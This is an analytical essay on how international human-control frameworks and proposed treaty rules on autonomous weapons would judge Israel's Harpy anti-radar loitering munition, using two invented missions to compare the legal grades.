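# How human control frameworks grade the Harpy anti-radiation loitering munition

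## What Harpy does, and two missions to test it on

Harpy is an unmanned aircraft that searches for air-defence radars and destroys them by diving onto them with a warhead. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s and still sells a modernised version. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. With most loitering munitions, a person watches a video feed and picks the target, but Harpy's crew only programs it on the ground and launches it. It then searches for, selects and attacks targets by itself. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

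Much of the international debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that nobody has fielded yet, whereas Harpy has been in service for decades. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only four loitering weapons in service that could carry out an attack from search to impact without a person. All four were Israeli, and Harpy was the oldest. It is therefore a useful test for the frameworks that researchers, diplomats, campaigners and the Red Cross have drawn up to decide how much control people should keep over a weapon. Several of those frameworks never mention Harpy, so a verdict can only come from applying their criteria, and it has less authority than one the assessor published.

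Harpy was designed to search for a long time without an operator. A surface-to-air missile battery needs radar to find aircraft, and a radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. Older anti-radiation missiles home on that signal, but a radar crew that expects one can switch off for the short time it is in flight. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which draws on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the American HARM missile has about four and a half minutes and 55 miles (90 km) between launch and impact, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles (480 km). A crew that keeps its radar off for hours is no longer defending its airspace, so Harpy may serve its purpose even if it hits nothing.

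Gettinger (2023), in *One way attack*, traces the idea of leaving out the operator to AXILLARY, a project that the Pentagon's research agency began in 1973. The project aimed to build cheap drones that would circle until a radar came on and then dive into it. Doing without a remote pilot kept down their cost and complexity. "We don't want a man in the loop," Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette of the US Air Force told Congress in 1975. AXILLARY and its successors never produced a working weapon, and Israel's Harpy became the first commercial success of the type.

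### From launch to impact

The fullest public description of the original weapon is Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. The crew plans the mission in the battery's ground control centre and programs each aircraft separately. Just before launch, a simulator tests the seeker by feeding it a radar signal. A rocket then pushes the aircraft out of its sealed canister, which normally sits on a truck. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), prepared with IAI's help, adds that the wings then unfold and a piston engine with a pusher propeller takes over.

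Harpy flies along programmed waypoints to its patrol area. On arrival, according to SIPRI, it switches on its anti-radiation seeker, which detects radar emissions and steers the weapon to their source. The seeker is passive, meaning it transmits nothing, and it detects emissions along the flight path and to both sides of it.

When the seeker picks up a signal, the onboard computer compares it with a stored library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. This library is Harpy's target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack. A receiver can tell one type of radar from another by its frequency and by the length and spacing of its pulses. It is not publicly known how reliably Harpy does this. IAI's *HARPY*, a brochure from October 2025, advertises a "state-of-the-art" seeker with wide coverage but gives no error rate.

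If the signal matches, Harpy dives almost vertically and homes on the transmission. The dive is steep because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead. The warhead explodes just above the radar to do the most damage to the antenna and, in Defense Update's words, "surrounding facilities".

If the radar crew switches off the radar, Harpy can break off its dive and go back to circling. If no radar transmits during the whole mission, the weapon destroys itself over an area its operators chose beforehand. According to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, the newer version has several programmable attack scenarios, so if it fails to find its primary target, it can attack a secondary one or crash in a set place.

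The sequence never waits for a person, though sources disagree about this. SIPRI says the newer version has an additional mode in which an operator supervises the attack, and according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016), operators steer even the original using an onboard camera. IAI, which makes Harpy, lists it as "Fully Autonomous" on its current product page and describes its sister weapon, Harop, as the one with cameras and an operator. (A smaller relative, Mini Harpy, carries both a radiation seeker and a camera.) IAI's description is more likely to be right, and StrategyPage may have confused the two aircraft. The disagreement doesn't matter for a mission flown without a data link.

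### The original and Harpy NG

In February 2016 IAI presented Harpy NG ("New Generation") at the Singapore Airshow. Harpy NG combines a new seeker with the Harop airframe. According to Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016), the seeker covers much lower frequencies because modern air-defence radars had moved to lower bands that the old seeker did not cover well. The airframe gives Harpy NG longer endurance, more range and a higher ceiling than the original Harpy.

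IAI has since dropped the suffix, and its 2025 brochure calls the current weapon HARPY. An undated reference to "Harpy" can therefore mean either version, and some published descriptions mix the two. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a briefing for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists a 2.1-metre Harpy with a 15 kg warhead and nine hours of flight. The length is the original's, but the flight time is almost certainly the NG's. Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists the versions separately, taking its figures for the original from a US Army equipment guide and those for the NG from IAI.

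| Figures from | Version | Endurance | Range | Speed | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettinger | Original | 9 h | 150 km | 416 km/h (top) | 32 kg |
| StrategyPage | Original | 6 h | – | 185 km/h (top) | 23 kg |
| Brookings | Not specified | 2.5 h of search | over 480 km of travel | – | – |
| Slijper | Not specified | 9 h | – | – | 15 kg |
| Gettinger | NG | 9 h | 200 km | – | 16 kg |
| Ynetnews | NG | about 9 h | – | 120 km/h (average) | 15 kg |
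| Defense Update | NG | about 6 h of loitering | – | – | 15 kg |
| The Aviationist | NG | – | – | 417 km/h (top) | – |

A warhead weight of 15 or 16 kg is a safe figure for the Harpy NG. The 32 kg figure, if it is right at all, applies to the original Harpy, but Ynetnews and Defense Update both report that the older model also carried 15 kg. StrategyPage gives 23 kg, which matches no other source. The original's warhead weight is therefore unsettled, which matters mainly for estimating how far the blast reaches beyond the radar.

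Endurance matters more, because several frameworks depend on it. Gettinger gives nine hours for both versions, which is hard to reconcile with IAI's statement that NG loiters longer than its predecessor. Ynetnews puts the gain at 40 per cent. If NG flies for nine hours, that implies about six and a half for the original, close to StrategyPage's six. The best estimates are therefore roughly six hours for the original and nine for NG. Defense Update's six hours for NG may count only the time over the target area. Scharre's figure of two and a half hours is the outlier, and it also covers only the search, not the whole flight.

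A nine-hour flight at 120 km/h covers 1,080 km, more than five times the listed range of 200 km. The listed range is presumably the distance from the launcher at which the weapon can work. The two speed figures for the original Harpy are too far apart to reconcile, but top speed is a poor guide to patrol speed, since an aircraft that has to stay up for hours flies slowly.

### What the crew decides, and what the seeker detects

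Before launch, the crew sets the patrol area, the types of radar to attack, their order of priority, and where an unused weapon will destroy itself. The crew also decides when to launch and how many Harpys to send. A full battery of the original version has three trucks with 18 launchers each, enough for 54 Harpys at once.

IAI advertises that Harpy needs no "prior intelligence on the target's location", so the crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is. The person who orders the launch may not know which radar the weapon will hit, where in the area or when it will hit, or whether it will hit anything. Brookings compares such weapons to an airborne mine. With both, people put an explosive in a place, and whatever fits its trigger sets it off. Unlike a mine in the ground, Harpy lasts only until its fuel runs out.

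After launch, Harpy's only information about a possible target comes from radio emissions. Its seeker cannot detect a radar that is switched off. It also cannot detect the people or buildings near a radar, such as the soldiers who operate it, a family living next door, or a clinic across the road. A radar in an empty field produces the same signal as the same radar in a schoolyard, so the weapon treats them alike, although the blast would have very different results.

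The same limit applies to the aborted dive, since Harpy breaks off only if the transmission ends. If a bus stops beside the radar while Harpy is on its way down, the signal doesn't change and the dive continues. An operator with Harop's camera could see the bus and break off. Defense Update mentions that IAI had offered foreign customers a pairing of search and attack drones that would add visual identification, which indicates that the original Harpy lacks it. There is a separate dispute over whether a matching signal proves even that its source is a lawful target.

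### Meaningful human control and the duties of an attacker

Most of the frameworks start from meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough control over each use of force to judge it and answer for it. The phrase is popular partly because it leaves open how much control is enough. Slijper, writing for PAX, defines killer robots as weapons that can operate without meaningful human control over their critical functions, chiefly selecting targets and applying force, and wants a person to remain in the loop for those functions. A military planner could reply that people do control Harpy, because they choose the area, the hours and the kinds of radar to attack, and the weapon carries out their choice. The dispute over Harpy is whether decisions made before launch can count as control over an attack that happens hours later, at a location nobody chose.

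The frameworks also rely on three duties in the law of armed conflict, set out in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined that treaty, but states widely accept the core of these duties as customary law, which binds everyone.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become one when troops move in and stop being one when they leave. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, because its intrinsic character is military. This helps Harpy a good deal, because the entry in its library does not go out of date between launch and attack, as "the building where the headquarters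 was this morning" would.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. That judgement depends on who and what is near the radar at the moment of impact, which the nature of the target does not reveal and the seeker cannot detect. A commander has to make the judgement before launch, for every place in the search area where a radar might turn up.

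Taking precautions in attack means verifying the target as far as feasible, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancelling an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can cancel a Harpy attack without a link to the weapon, so its operators have to take all the precautions during planning. SIPRI describes the same burden for Brimstone, a British missile that can also search an assigned area for targets of a set type. Its operator has to assess beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces in that area are at risk.

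Lawyers disagree about whether weapons that cannot make such judgements themselves are lawful. SIPRI describes this dispute over robotic sentry guns. One side holds that a gun that cannot tell civilians from soldiers or weigh proportionality is unlawful in fully autonomous mode wherever it is placed. The other side holds that it could be lawful where one can reasonably expect no civilians, as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. For Harpy, the same disagreement is about where and for how long one may send it.

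### Two invented missions

Two imaginary missions make it possible to compare the frameworks on equal terms. Neither describes a real operation.

In the **wide mission**, one Harpy searches a 50 km by 50 km box (2,500 square kilometres) for six hours. The box contains two towns and an airport. The commander suspects that the enemy has mobile air-defence radars in the region but has not located any of them.

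In the **tight mission**, one Harpy spends twenty minutes searching a 5 km by 5 km box (25 square kilometres) of empty desert where friendly sensors detected an air-defence radar minutes earlier.

Both missions use the same target profile, a list of air-defence radar types. In both, the weapon has no link to an operator, so nobody can watch it, redirect it or call it off after launch.

The wide mission suits Harpy NG better than the original, which would use most of its roughly six hours of fuel on the search and have little left for the flight there. Either version could fly the tight mission if the launcher is close and the crew can program the search to end early. A distant launch would make the sighting stale, since flying 30 km at 185 km/h takes about ten minutes. Defense Update mentions Harpy's use in support of "time limited strike packages" but doesn't explain how the limit works,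 so the twenty-minute cut-off is an assumption.

The wide mission covers a hundred times the area for eighteen times as long, so its exposure, measured as area multiplied by time, is 1,800 times as large. Even this figure understates the difference, because an hour over a town puts more civilians at risk than an hour over sand. In six hours a market can open, a flight can land, and a mobile radar that was in a field at launch can move into one of the towns. The commander's estimate of civilian harm, made at the start, would have to hold through all of these changes. In the desert, the estimate has to hold only for the flight there plus twenty minutes, over ground the commander believes is empty. It can still be wrong, because if herders have camped beside the radar, Harpy will not detect them there either.

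The two missions differ in time, area, surroundings and prior knowledge, so if a framework rejects the wide mission and accepts the tight one, the result doesn't yet show which difference mattered. It helps to change one feature at a time, for example by sending Harpy over the empty desert box for six hours, or over one of the towns for twenty minutes, and checking whether the verdict changes. Every version has the same type of target and lacks a communications link, so a framework that rules out that type of target or requires a link must also reject the tight mission.

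## The SIPRI–ICRC control measures: why hours of searching count against Harpy

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to turn the idea of human control into practical measures. The report draws on a two-day workshop where experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. Its views are the authors' own, not those of either institution. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) says that states received the findings well and that the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons included some of them in a 2020 summary.

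The joint report never mentions Harpy. The grades below come from applying its criteria, and its authors might dispute some of them.

SIPRI's 2017 survey, which Boulanin also co-wrote, does discuss Harpy. In it, SIPRI states that the weapon "operates in complete autonomy" but does not judge whether that is acceptable. SIPRI expected most states and outside experts to find most existing autonomous functions unproblematic. It also proposed loitering weapons as a test case for diplomats, who would vary the area, the operator's connection to the weapon during the search, and the loiter time, meaning how long the weapon can search before it has to attack or self-destruct, or runs out of fuel.

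### What the user must know and decide

Boulanin and colleagues want control measures that reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit. Their test has two parts. The user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the place where it is used, which requires understanding both the weapon and its surroundings. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack and have real influence over how the weapon functions during it.

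A mission can pass one part and fail the other, because a commander might be quite sure that Harpy will hurt no civilians without knowing which radar it will destroy.

The measures come in three kinds:

- **Controls on the weapon's parameters** limit the type of target, the search area (the ground within which the weapon may find and attack a target), the duration and the weapon's effects. They also include fail-safes.
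- **Controls on the environment** keep civilians away from the weapon, or keep the weapon away from civilians.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction** mainly mean human supervision, an arrangement in which a person watches the weapon work and can stop an attack (also called "human on the loop").

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* says that most situations will probably require all three kinds of control measure, in proportions that depend on the case. Where one kind is weak, the others have to be stronger. The paper sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so the two invented missions, which lie near opposite extremes, are much easier to grade than missions in between.

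Harpy's simplicity counts in its favor. Boulanin and colleagues worry most about weapons that use machine learning, because even the designers may be unable to predict or explain what such weapons do. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software. Harpy, which compares a signal with a stored library, presumably does too. Its crew can know fairly well what will trigger an attack, but not what will be next to the radar when Harpy strikes.

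### The two missions, measure by measure

All the grades in this table are derived from the joint report's criteria.

| Measure | Wide mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Pass | Pass |
| Search area | Fail | Pass |
| Duration | Fail | Pass, if the crew can program the cut-off |
| Weapon effects | Known blast, unknown surroundings | Known blast, surroundings probably empty |
| Fail-safes | Partial | Partial |
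| Exclusion of civilians | Fail | Probable pass |
| Supervision | Fail | Fail |

Harpy does best on **target type**. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a user can sometimes reasonably assume at launch that everything matching the target profile will be a military objective. The profile must cover only objects that are military by nature and whose nature is unlikely to change while the weapon operates. Boulanin and colleagues give warships and incoming missiles as examples, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds military radars. A bridge doesn't qualify, because it can stop being a military objective when the army stops using it.

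The profile also has to be narrow. If it covers objects that civilians also use, the operators must reliably keep all the civilian ones out of the search area. In the wide mission, an airport may have its own radars, and the crew would need to be sure that none of them resembles an entry in Harpy's library.

Boulanin and colleagues also suggest programming no-strike areas, such as hospitals, schools or districts where civilians are likely to be. Excluding the towns and the airport would remove most of the foreseeable danger from the wide mission. But published descriptions of Harpy mention only a patrol area and a place for self-destruction, with no excluded zones inside the patrol area, so the wide mission can't rely on such zones.

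On **weapon effects**, the user should know the type and number of munitions. One Harpy carries one warhead and can strike once, which limits the harm a single mission can do, though a salvo of 54 could do far more. The crew will know the warhead's weight, even if the public figures disagree. But in the wide mission they don't know who will be within range of the blast.

The joint report's **fail-safes** are mechanisms that stop or destroy a weapon when it malfunctions or leaves its limits in time or space. Harpy's self-destruction over a chosen area is a good example. It disposes of a Harpy that has found nothing to attack, but doesn't help when one finds a real radar beside a school and works as designed. The tight mission also depends on a fail-safe, the assumed twenty-minute cut-off.

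For **the environment**, Boulanin and colleagues ask how far the user can predict, observe and control it, and how the enemy can interfere. Operators of air-defence systems can warn civilian aircraft and ships to stay away, and on land an army can put up fences and signs. Harpy's operators can rarely do either, because they send it over enemy-held ground. Boulanin and colleagues also count choosing a place without civilians as control over the environment. Harpy's operators can still do this, and they do in the tight mission but not in the wide one.

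Enemy interference is a problem in both missions. The authors think that current autonomous weapons can operate safely and reliably without direct supervision only in very restricted situations, partly because of decoys and spoofing. Harpy homes on a signal that the enemy can imitate. A fake emitter in the desert could cause the attacker to waste a weapon, but one on a roof in one of the towns could draw the warhead to that building.

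**Supervision** is the easiest measure to grade. The ICRC says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. Without a link, both missions fail this measure.

Adding a link wouldn't fully solve the wide mission's problem, because people are bad at watching machines that rarely require intervention. Boulanin and colleagues cite two friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot air-defence system. The commander in charge described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone watching Harpy search for six hours would face a milder version of the same problem. They also cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which running robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. If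 Harpy's seeker and warhead count as a single payload, one aircraft needs three people and a full salvo of 54 needs 109.

The enemy might also jam the link, as one would expect around air defences. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that if the link may fail, the user needs stricter limits on targets and better fail-safes, whereas a defender of Harpy could argue that the likelihood of jamming makes supervision pointless.

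Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states object to compulsory supervision, arguing that it could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The ICRC's account of what makes autonomous weapons different provides a decent answer. With an ordinary missile, the user picks the target, time and place at launch, even if the missile takes a while to arrive. The tight mission comes close to that because the commander has a particular radar in mind, whereas in the wide mission the commander only suspects that there are radars somewhere.

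### Does every autonomous weapon have a supervisor?

Boulanin and colleagues state that all existing autonomous weapons "are operated under direct human supervision". If this is right, no army uses Harpy as it is used in either mission, and there is little point in grading the missions.

The claim that all existing autonomous weapons have real-time supervision is almost certainly wrong. In the same passage, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* counts landmines as a crude form of autonomous weapon and calls their supervision impossible. It says only that "most" loitering munitions are "intended to operate under human supervision". Its discussion also relies on SIPRI's 2017 survey, the source of the description of Harpy as completely autonomous. Ten months earlier, the ICRC had written that "almost all" existing autonomous weapons have real-time supervision, and it repeated those words in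 2026. The ICRC's claim is better because it allows Harpy to be an exception.

A drone watching the area while Harpy searches would not by itself provide supervision as the SIPRI–ICRC report defines it. The report accepts that supervision of a loitering munition may rely on outside surveillance instead of the weapon's own sensors, but supervision must include the power to intervene, and an observer with no link to Harpy can't stop it. SIPRI says Harpy NG also has a supervised mode, but thinks users reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences, which is the job Harpy was designed for.

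Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules draw on existing practice. A rule requiring weapons to have a supervisor would go beyond that practice, because at least one offensive weapon, Harpy, has gone without one for decades. A state that owns Harpy could cite this against such a rule.

According to SIPRI, Germany, Britain and the United States all started developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, but cancelled them before they entered service, partly because of cost and technical trouble and partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it couldn't control at all times. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the first version of its current position paper, lists "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions among the trends that could erode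 today's limits. Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is an early example of such a weapon.

### The argument from loiter time

Harpy's long search is its main selling point, and under these criteria it is also a serious weakness. Boulanin and colleagues spread their reasoning over several chapters. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. An attack begins when someone activates the weapon. From then on, anything in the search area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the weapon hasn't detected it yet.
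2. The law requires attackers to judge the circumstances at the time of the attack. The assumptions they made at launch therefore have to stay true until the weapon strikes.
3. Circumstances change. Civilians arrive, soldiers surrender, or an army moves out of a building.
4. The longer the weapon operates, the more likely such a change becomes.
5. A user who can't supervise the weapon can't respond to the change.

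According to the SIPRI–ICRC report, duration needs strict limits. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area, fail-safes and tighter control of the environment to compensate. If it has supervisors, the system must also help them stay alert.

The third premise applies only partly to Harpy, because its targets stay military while their surroundings change. The argument therefore concerns mainly proportionality and precautions, and distinction much less. Defending a six-hour search on the grounds that radars are always military addresses only distinction, which is the easier issue.

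A made-up example shows how much search time can matter. If each hour carried a 5 per cent chance of some change that would make a strike unlawful, the chance of at least one such change would be about 1.7 per cent over twenty minutes and about 26 per cent over six hours. Nobody knows the real hourly figure, which certainly varies and might be close to zero in an empty desert.

That last possibility becomes clearer if the missions swap durations. Suppose Harpy searches the small desert box for six hours. The long duration counts against it, but the target profile is narrow, the area is small and there is probably nobody there. Whether the mission passes depends on how confident the commander can be that the desert will stay empty, and having another aircraft watch the area would help. I would expect SIPRI and the ICRC to be uneasy about this mission, but their criteria don't clearly rule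 it out.

Suppose Harpy searches one of the towns for twenty minutes. The short duration hardly helps, because the civilians are there from the start. Boulanin and colleagues hold that where targets may be among concentrations of civilians, a user can't foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone, and needs real-time supervision as well as limits on time and space. This mission has no supervision, so it fails that requirement. Hours of searching are therefore dangerous mostly because conditions near the target can change in that time, and a short search over a town can be more dangerous than a long one away from civilians.

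Loiter time isn't bad in itself, because an operator with a camera and a data link can use the extra hours to wait until bystanders leave. Harpy can't do this on its own.

Some of the workshop's experts thought that a sufficiently capable weapon could one day need much less human control during an attack. For Harpy, that might mean a version that recognises people near the radar and breaks off the attack. Other experts thought that the law requires people to make these judgements however good the machine is. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum in practice, so their disagreement makes little difference to the current Harpy.

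### When does the attack begin?

Lawyers dispute the first premise. Some hold that an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues reject this view, arguing that people and objects are already in danger before then, as they are in a minefield. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute because, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out, one could say that a mine directly endangers people when a soldier lays it, or only when somebody comes near.

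The 2021 paper considers several possible starting points, including programming the weapon, activating it, its arrival in the target area and its selection of a target. It finds some support for activation in a United Nations protocol on mines, which treats placing a mine as using it. Activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. But the paper allows a possible exception for weapons that are activated outside the search area and start looking for targets only when they get there. Harpy fits this description because it switches on its seeker on arrival. The United States had gone further in a 2019 paper for the UN talks, arguing that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

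Suppose that in the wide mission Harpy flies for an hour to its search area, searches for six hours and dives for one minute. If the attack begins at activation, it lasts up to seven hours. If it begins on arrival, it lasts up to six. If it begins when Harpy selects a radar, it lasts about a minute. The long search then comes before the attack, so the first premise of the argument from loiter time no longer holds.

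This doesn't necessarily help the case for Harpy. If the attack lasts only a minute, the attacker's duties may apply during a minute when nobody can act on them. A critic could conclude that nobody has fulfilled them. A supporter could reply, as some states do, that the law requires only the precautions that are feasible at the time, and that none are feasible without a link. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that this reply leaves open what "at the time" means. If it means the moment of launch, many precautions are feasible, including choosing a smaller search area or not launching.

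Harpy's ability to break off a dive makes the problem harder. Suppose a radar shuts down, Harpy goes back to circling, and three hours later the same radar comes on again in a different place. If the attack began at activation, both dives are part of one attack. If it began at selection, the second dive might be a new attack or the continuation of a suspended one. According to the 2021 paper, a suspended attack may not require a new legal assessment, but a new attack presumably does, and with Harpy nobody would be able to make one.

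The ICRC's 2026 paper avoids much of the question of when an attack starts. It requires commanders to make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, and to allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The requirement is the same wherever one puts the start of the attack, so the definition probably doesn't change the grade of either mission, though it matters a good deal to lawyers. The task is at least manageable in the tight mission, but in the wide one the commander would have to consider every place where a mobile radar might stop in six hours, including the streets of two towns.

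### The opening for "some narrow circumstances"

The tight mission still has no supervision. Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people probably always need supervision or direct human control. For weapons aimed at objects, they say supervision might be unnecessary in "some narrow circumstances", for instance if limits on the weapon and control over the environment make the user certain enough that protected people and objects are not at risk.

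The tight mission is close to what the SIPRI–ICRC report describes, because it has a military target, a small area, a short search and probably no civilians. The most reasonable inference is that the tight mission narrowly passes and the wide mission fails. But there are at least three reasons to doubt that the tight mission passes.

The law protects civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, which can include the radar's own crew. A crew that wants to surrender can switch off the radar, which is the closest thing to a surrender signal that Harpy can detect, but a wounded crew might not be able to reach the switch.

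The second part of the test also requires judgement and intent in each attack. The commander intends to destroy a particular radar, but Harpy will accept as a target any radar in the search area that matches its library. The authors describe a strict ethical view on which a person must reason about every use of force. This would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at uninhabited military objects such as missiles and drones. A crewed radar wouldn't fall under that exception. The authors neither adopt nor dismiss this view.

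The third is that the opening fits awkwardly with other statements by the same people and institutions. Elsewhere, the joint report seems to treat supervision as necessary in "all but the most static and predictable" environments, and a war against mobile radars is rarely static. In 2019 the ICRC listed supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate among the "absolute minimum requirements". Both missions fail that standard if it is taken literally. The opening came later and deals specifically with weapons aimed at objects, so it deserves more weight here, but the ICRC's own position, which it developed into proposed treaty rules in 2021, may be stricter.

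Even if the tightly limited mission passes, it loses most of what makes Harpy useful. SIPRI notes that loitering weapons in autonomous mode work very much like anti-radiation missiles, and a Harpy that searches for only twenty minutes is close to being a slow anti-radiation missile. A radar crew that knows about the limit can wait until the time runs out. Under the joint report's criteria, Harpy's users could justify hours of searching only over ground they expect to stay empty, or with someone watching who can call it off.

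## Proposed treaty rules: would Harpy be banned or restricted?

The 2020 report gave governments non-binding advice. Since then, the ICRC and a group of diplomats in Geneva have drafted rules that could go into a treaty. Both drafts follow the two-tier model, which prohibits certain autonomous weapons and restricts how armed forces may use the rest. Switzerland's delegate described this model as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of the Geneva talks.

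Harpy could fall into the banned tier, the restricted tier, or both. It could fall into both because a prohibition can cover a way of using a weapon as well as a design. Neither draft names Harpy, so the grades below are inferred from the wording.

### Is a radar seeker "unpredictable"?

In May 2021, the ICRC called for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021). The first is weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because of their design or use. The second is weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".

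The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons must use "unpredictable" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one. Harpy is unpredictable in the ordinary sense, because its user doesn't know where, when or whether it will strike. But the ICRC regards this ignorance as a feature of every autonomous weapon, and describes a degree of unpredictability as "inherent" in using any of them. If that were enough for a ban, the ban would cover all autonomous weapons and leave nothing to restrict.

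The ICRC's example is a weapon whose users "could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger" a strike. They couldn't limit the weapon's effects or explain afterwards why it hit one thing and not another. Software that changes its own targeting criteria during a mission could cause this problem.

Harpy does fairly well on this test. Its users know that a signal in its library will trigger it, and an investigator could explain a strike the same way afterwards. The weak point is the seeker's error rate, which is not public. An army that didn't know the rate either would struggle to argue that it understood its weapon.

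The ICRC's background paper also gives some indirect evidence that the ICRC did not intend to ban weapons like Harpy. It lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars" among the systems that armies already use for specific tasks in narrow circumstances, and it gives military radars as an example of a suitable target. So Harpy's design almost certainly escapes the ban.

The wide mission is less clear, but it is more naturally treated as a breach of the restrictions than as a banned use. It could be argued that the ban applies because the effects of a strike include what the blast does to bystanders, which no commander can predict for every street in two towns over six hours. However, the ICRC deals separately with long searches, large areas and crowded surroundings, as risks to be managed under the restrictive tier. If the ban already covered every use with poorly foreseeable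 effects, limits on time and area would be largely redundant.

### Is a crewed radar a person?

Harpy's target profile contains radar signals and no people. But soldiers operate the radar, and a warhead that explodes just above it applies force to them. The 2021 wording, read literally, might cover that use of force.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) leaves little doubt that Harpy would fall outside its proposed ban on both missions. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. Harpy is triggered by a radar transmission, which fits neither description, even though a person switched the radar on. The paper also lists tanks and warships as acceptable targets, although they have crews.

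In 2021 the ICRC wrote that the ethical concerns behind this ban apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and are most acute when people are the target. It contrasted human targets with unmanned objects such as missiles. A crewed radar falls between the two, and the ICRC chose to handle such cases with restrictions.

### The ICRC's restrictions

If neither ban covers a weapon, the rules would still limit its targets, the duration, area and scale of its use, and the situations in which it may be used. They would also require human supervision.

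| ICRC restriction (2021) | Wide mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|
| Target types, such as only military objectives by nature | Pass | Pass |
| Duration | Fail | Pass |
| Area | Fail | Pass |
| Scale | Pass for one Harpy | Pass |
| Situations, such as only where no civilians are present | Fail | Probable pass |
| Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Fail | Fail |

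The ICRC sets no maximum duration or area, but it says the limits should "enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". This purpose is more helpful than a number would be. In the tight mission, the commander judges an attack on one radar in a roughly known place. In the wide mission, the commander has no specific attack to judge at launch, because the weapon is sent to hit any radar of certain types that transmits in the next six hours.

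Sending Harpy over the empty desert box for six hours is a harder case under this test. The commander still has one particular radar in mind, but the judgement about its surroundings may be hours old by the time Harpy strikes.

The limit on **scale** restricts how many strikes a weapon can carry out. A per-aircraft limit would not restrict a salvo of Harpys, so the treaty's drafters would have to set the limit per operation instead.

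The limit on **situations** would rule out the twenty-minute search over a town, and any shorter one, because civilians are present. The ICRC's examples of suitable places are the high seas far from shipping lanes and areas from which an army can keep civilians out.

**Supervision** determines whether the tight mission would be lawful. The 2020 report left room for unsupervised weapons aimed at objects in some narrow circumstances, but the 2021 position does not. It lists the ability to keep attacking when communications fail among the advantages supporters see in autonomous weapons, though it makes no exception for this. On a plain reading, a Harpy without a link would be unlawful even over empty desert.

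A defender of the tight mission could argue, though it is a bit strained, that the ICRC's call for "a combination of" limits might let a treaty accept very strict limits on time and place instead of supervision. The ICRC follows the target and situation limits with "such as", which marks them as examples, but it doesn't soften the supervision requirement in this way.

### The Geneva text and whether it covers Harpy

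Governments negotiate rules on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts began work in 2024 on a "rolling text", which the chair revised after each round of talks. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block an outcome.

The operative wording below comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Delegates kept changing it until the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the later debates show where the main changes were made. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the December text, another rolling text of 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report.

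The December text covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Harpy fits this definition even though a crew sets its target parameters beforehand. The word "lethal" in the group's title doesn't exempt Harpy, because the definition includes weapons used only to destroy objects.

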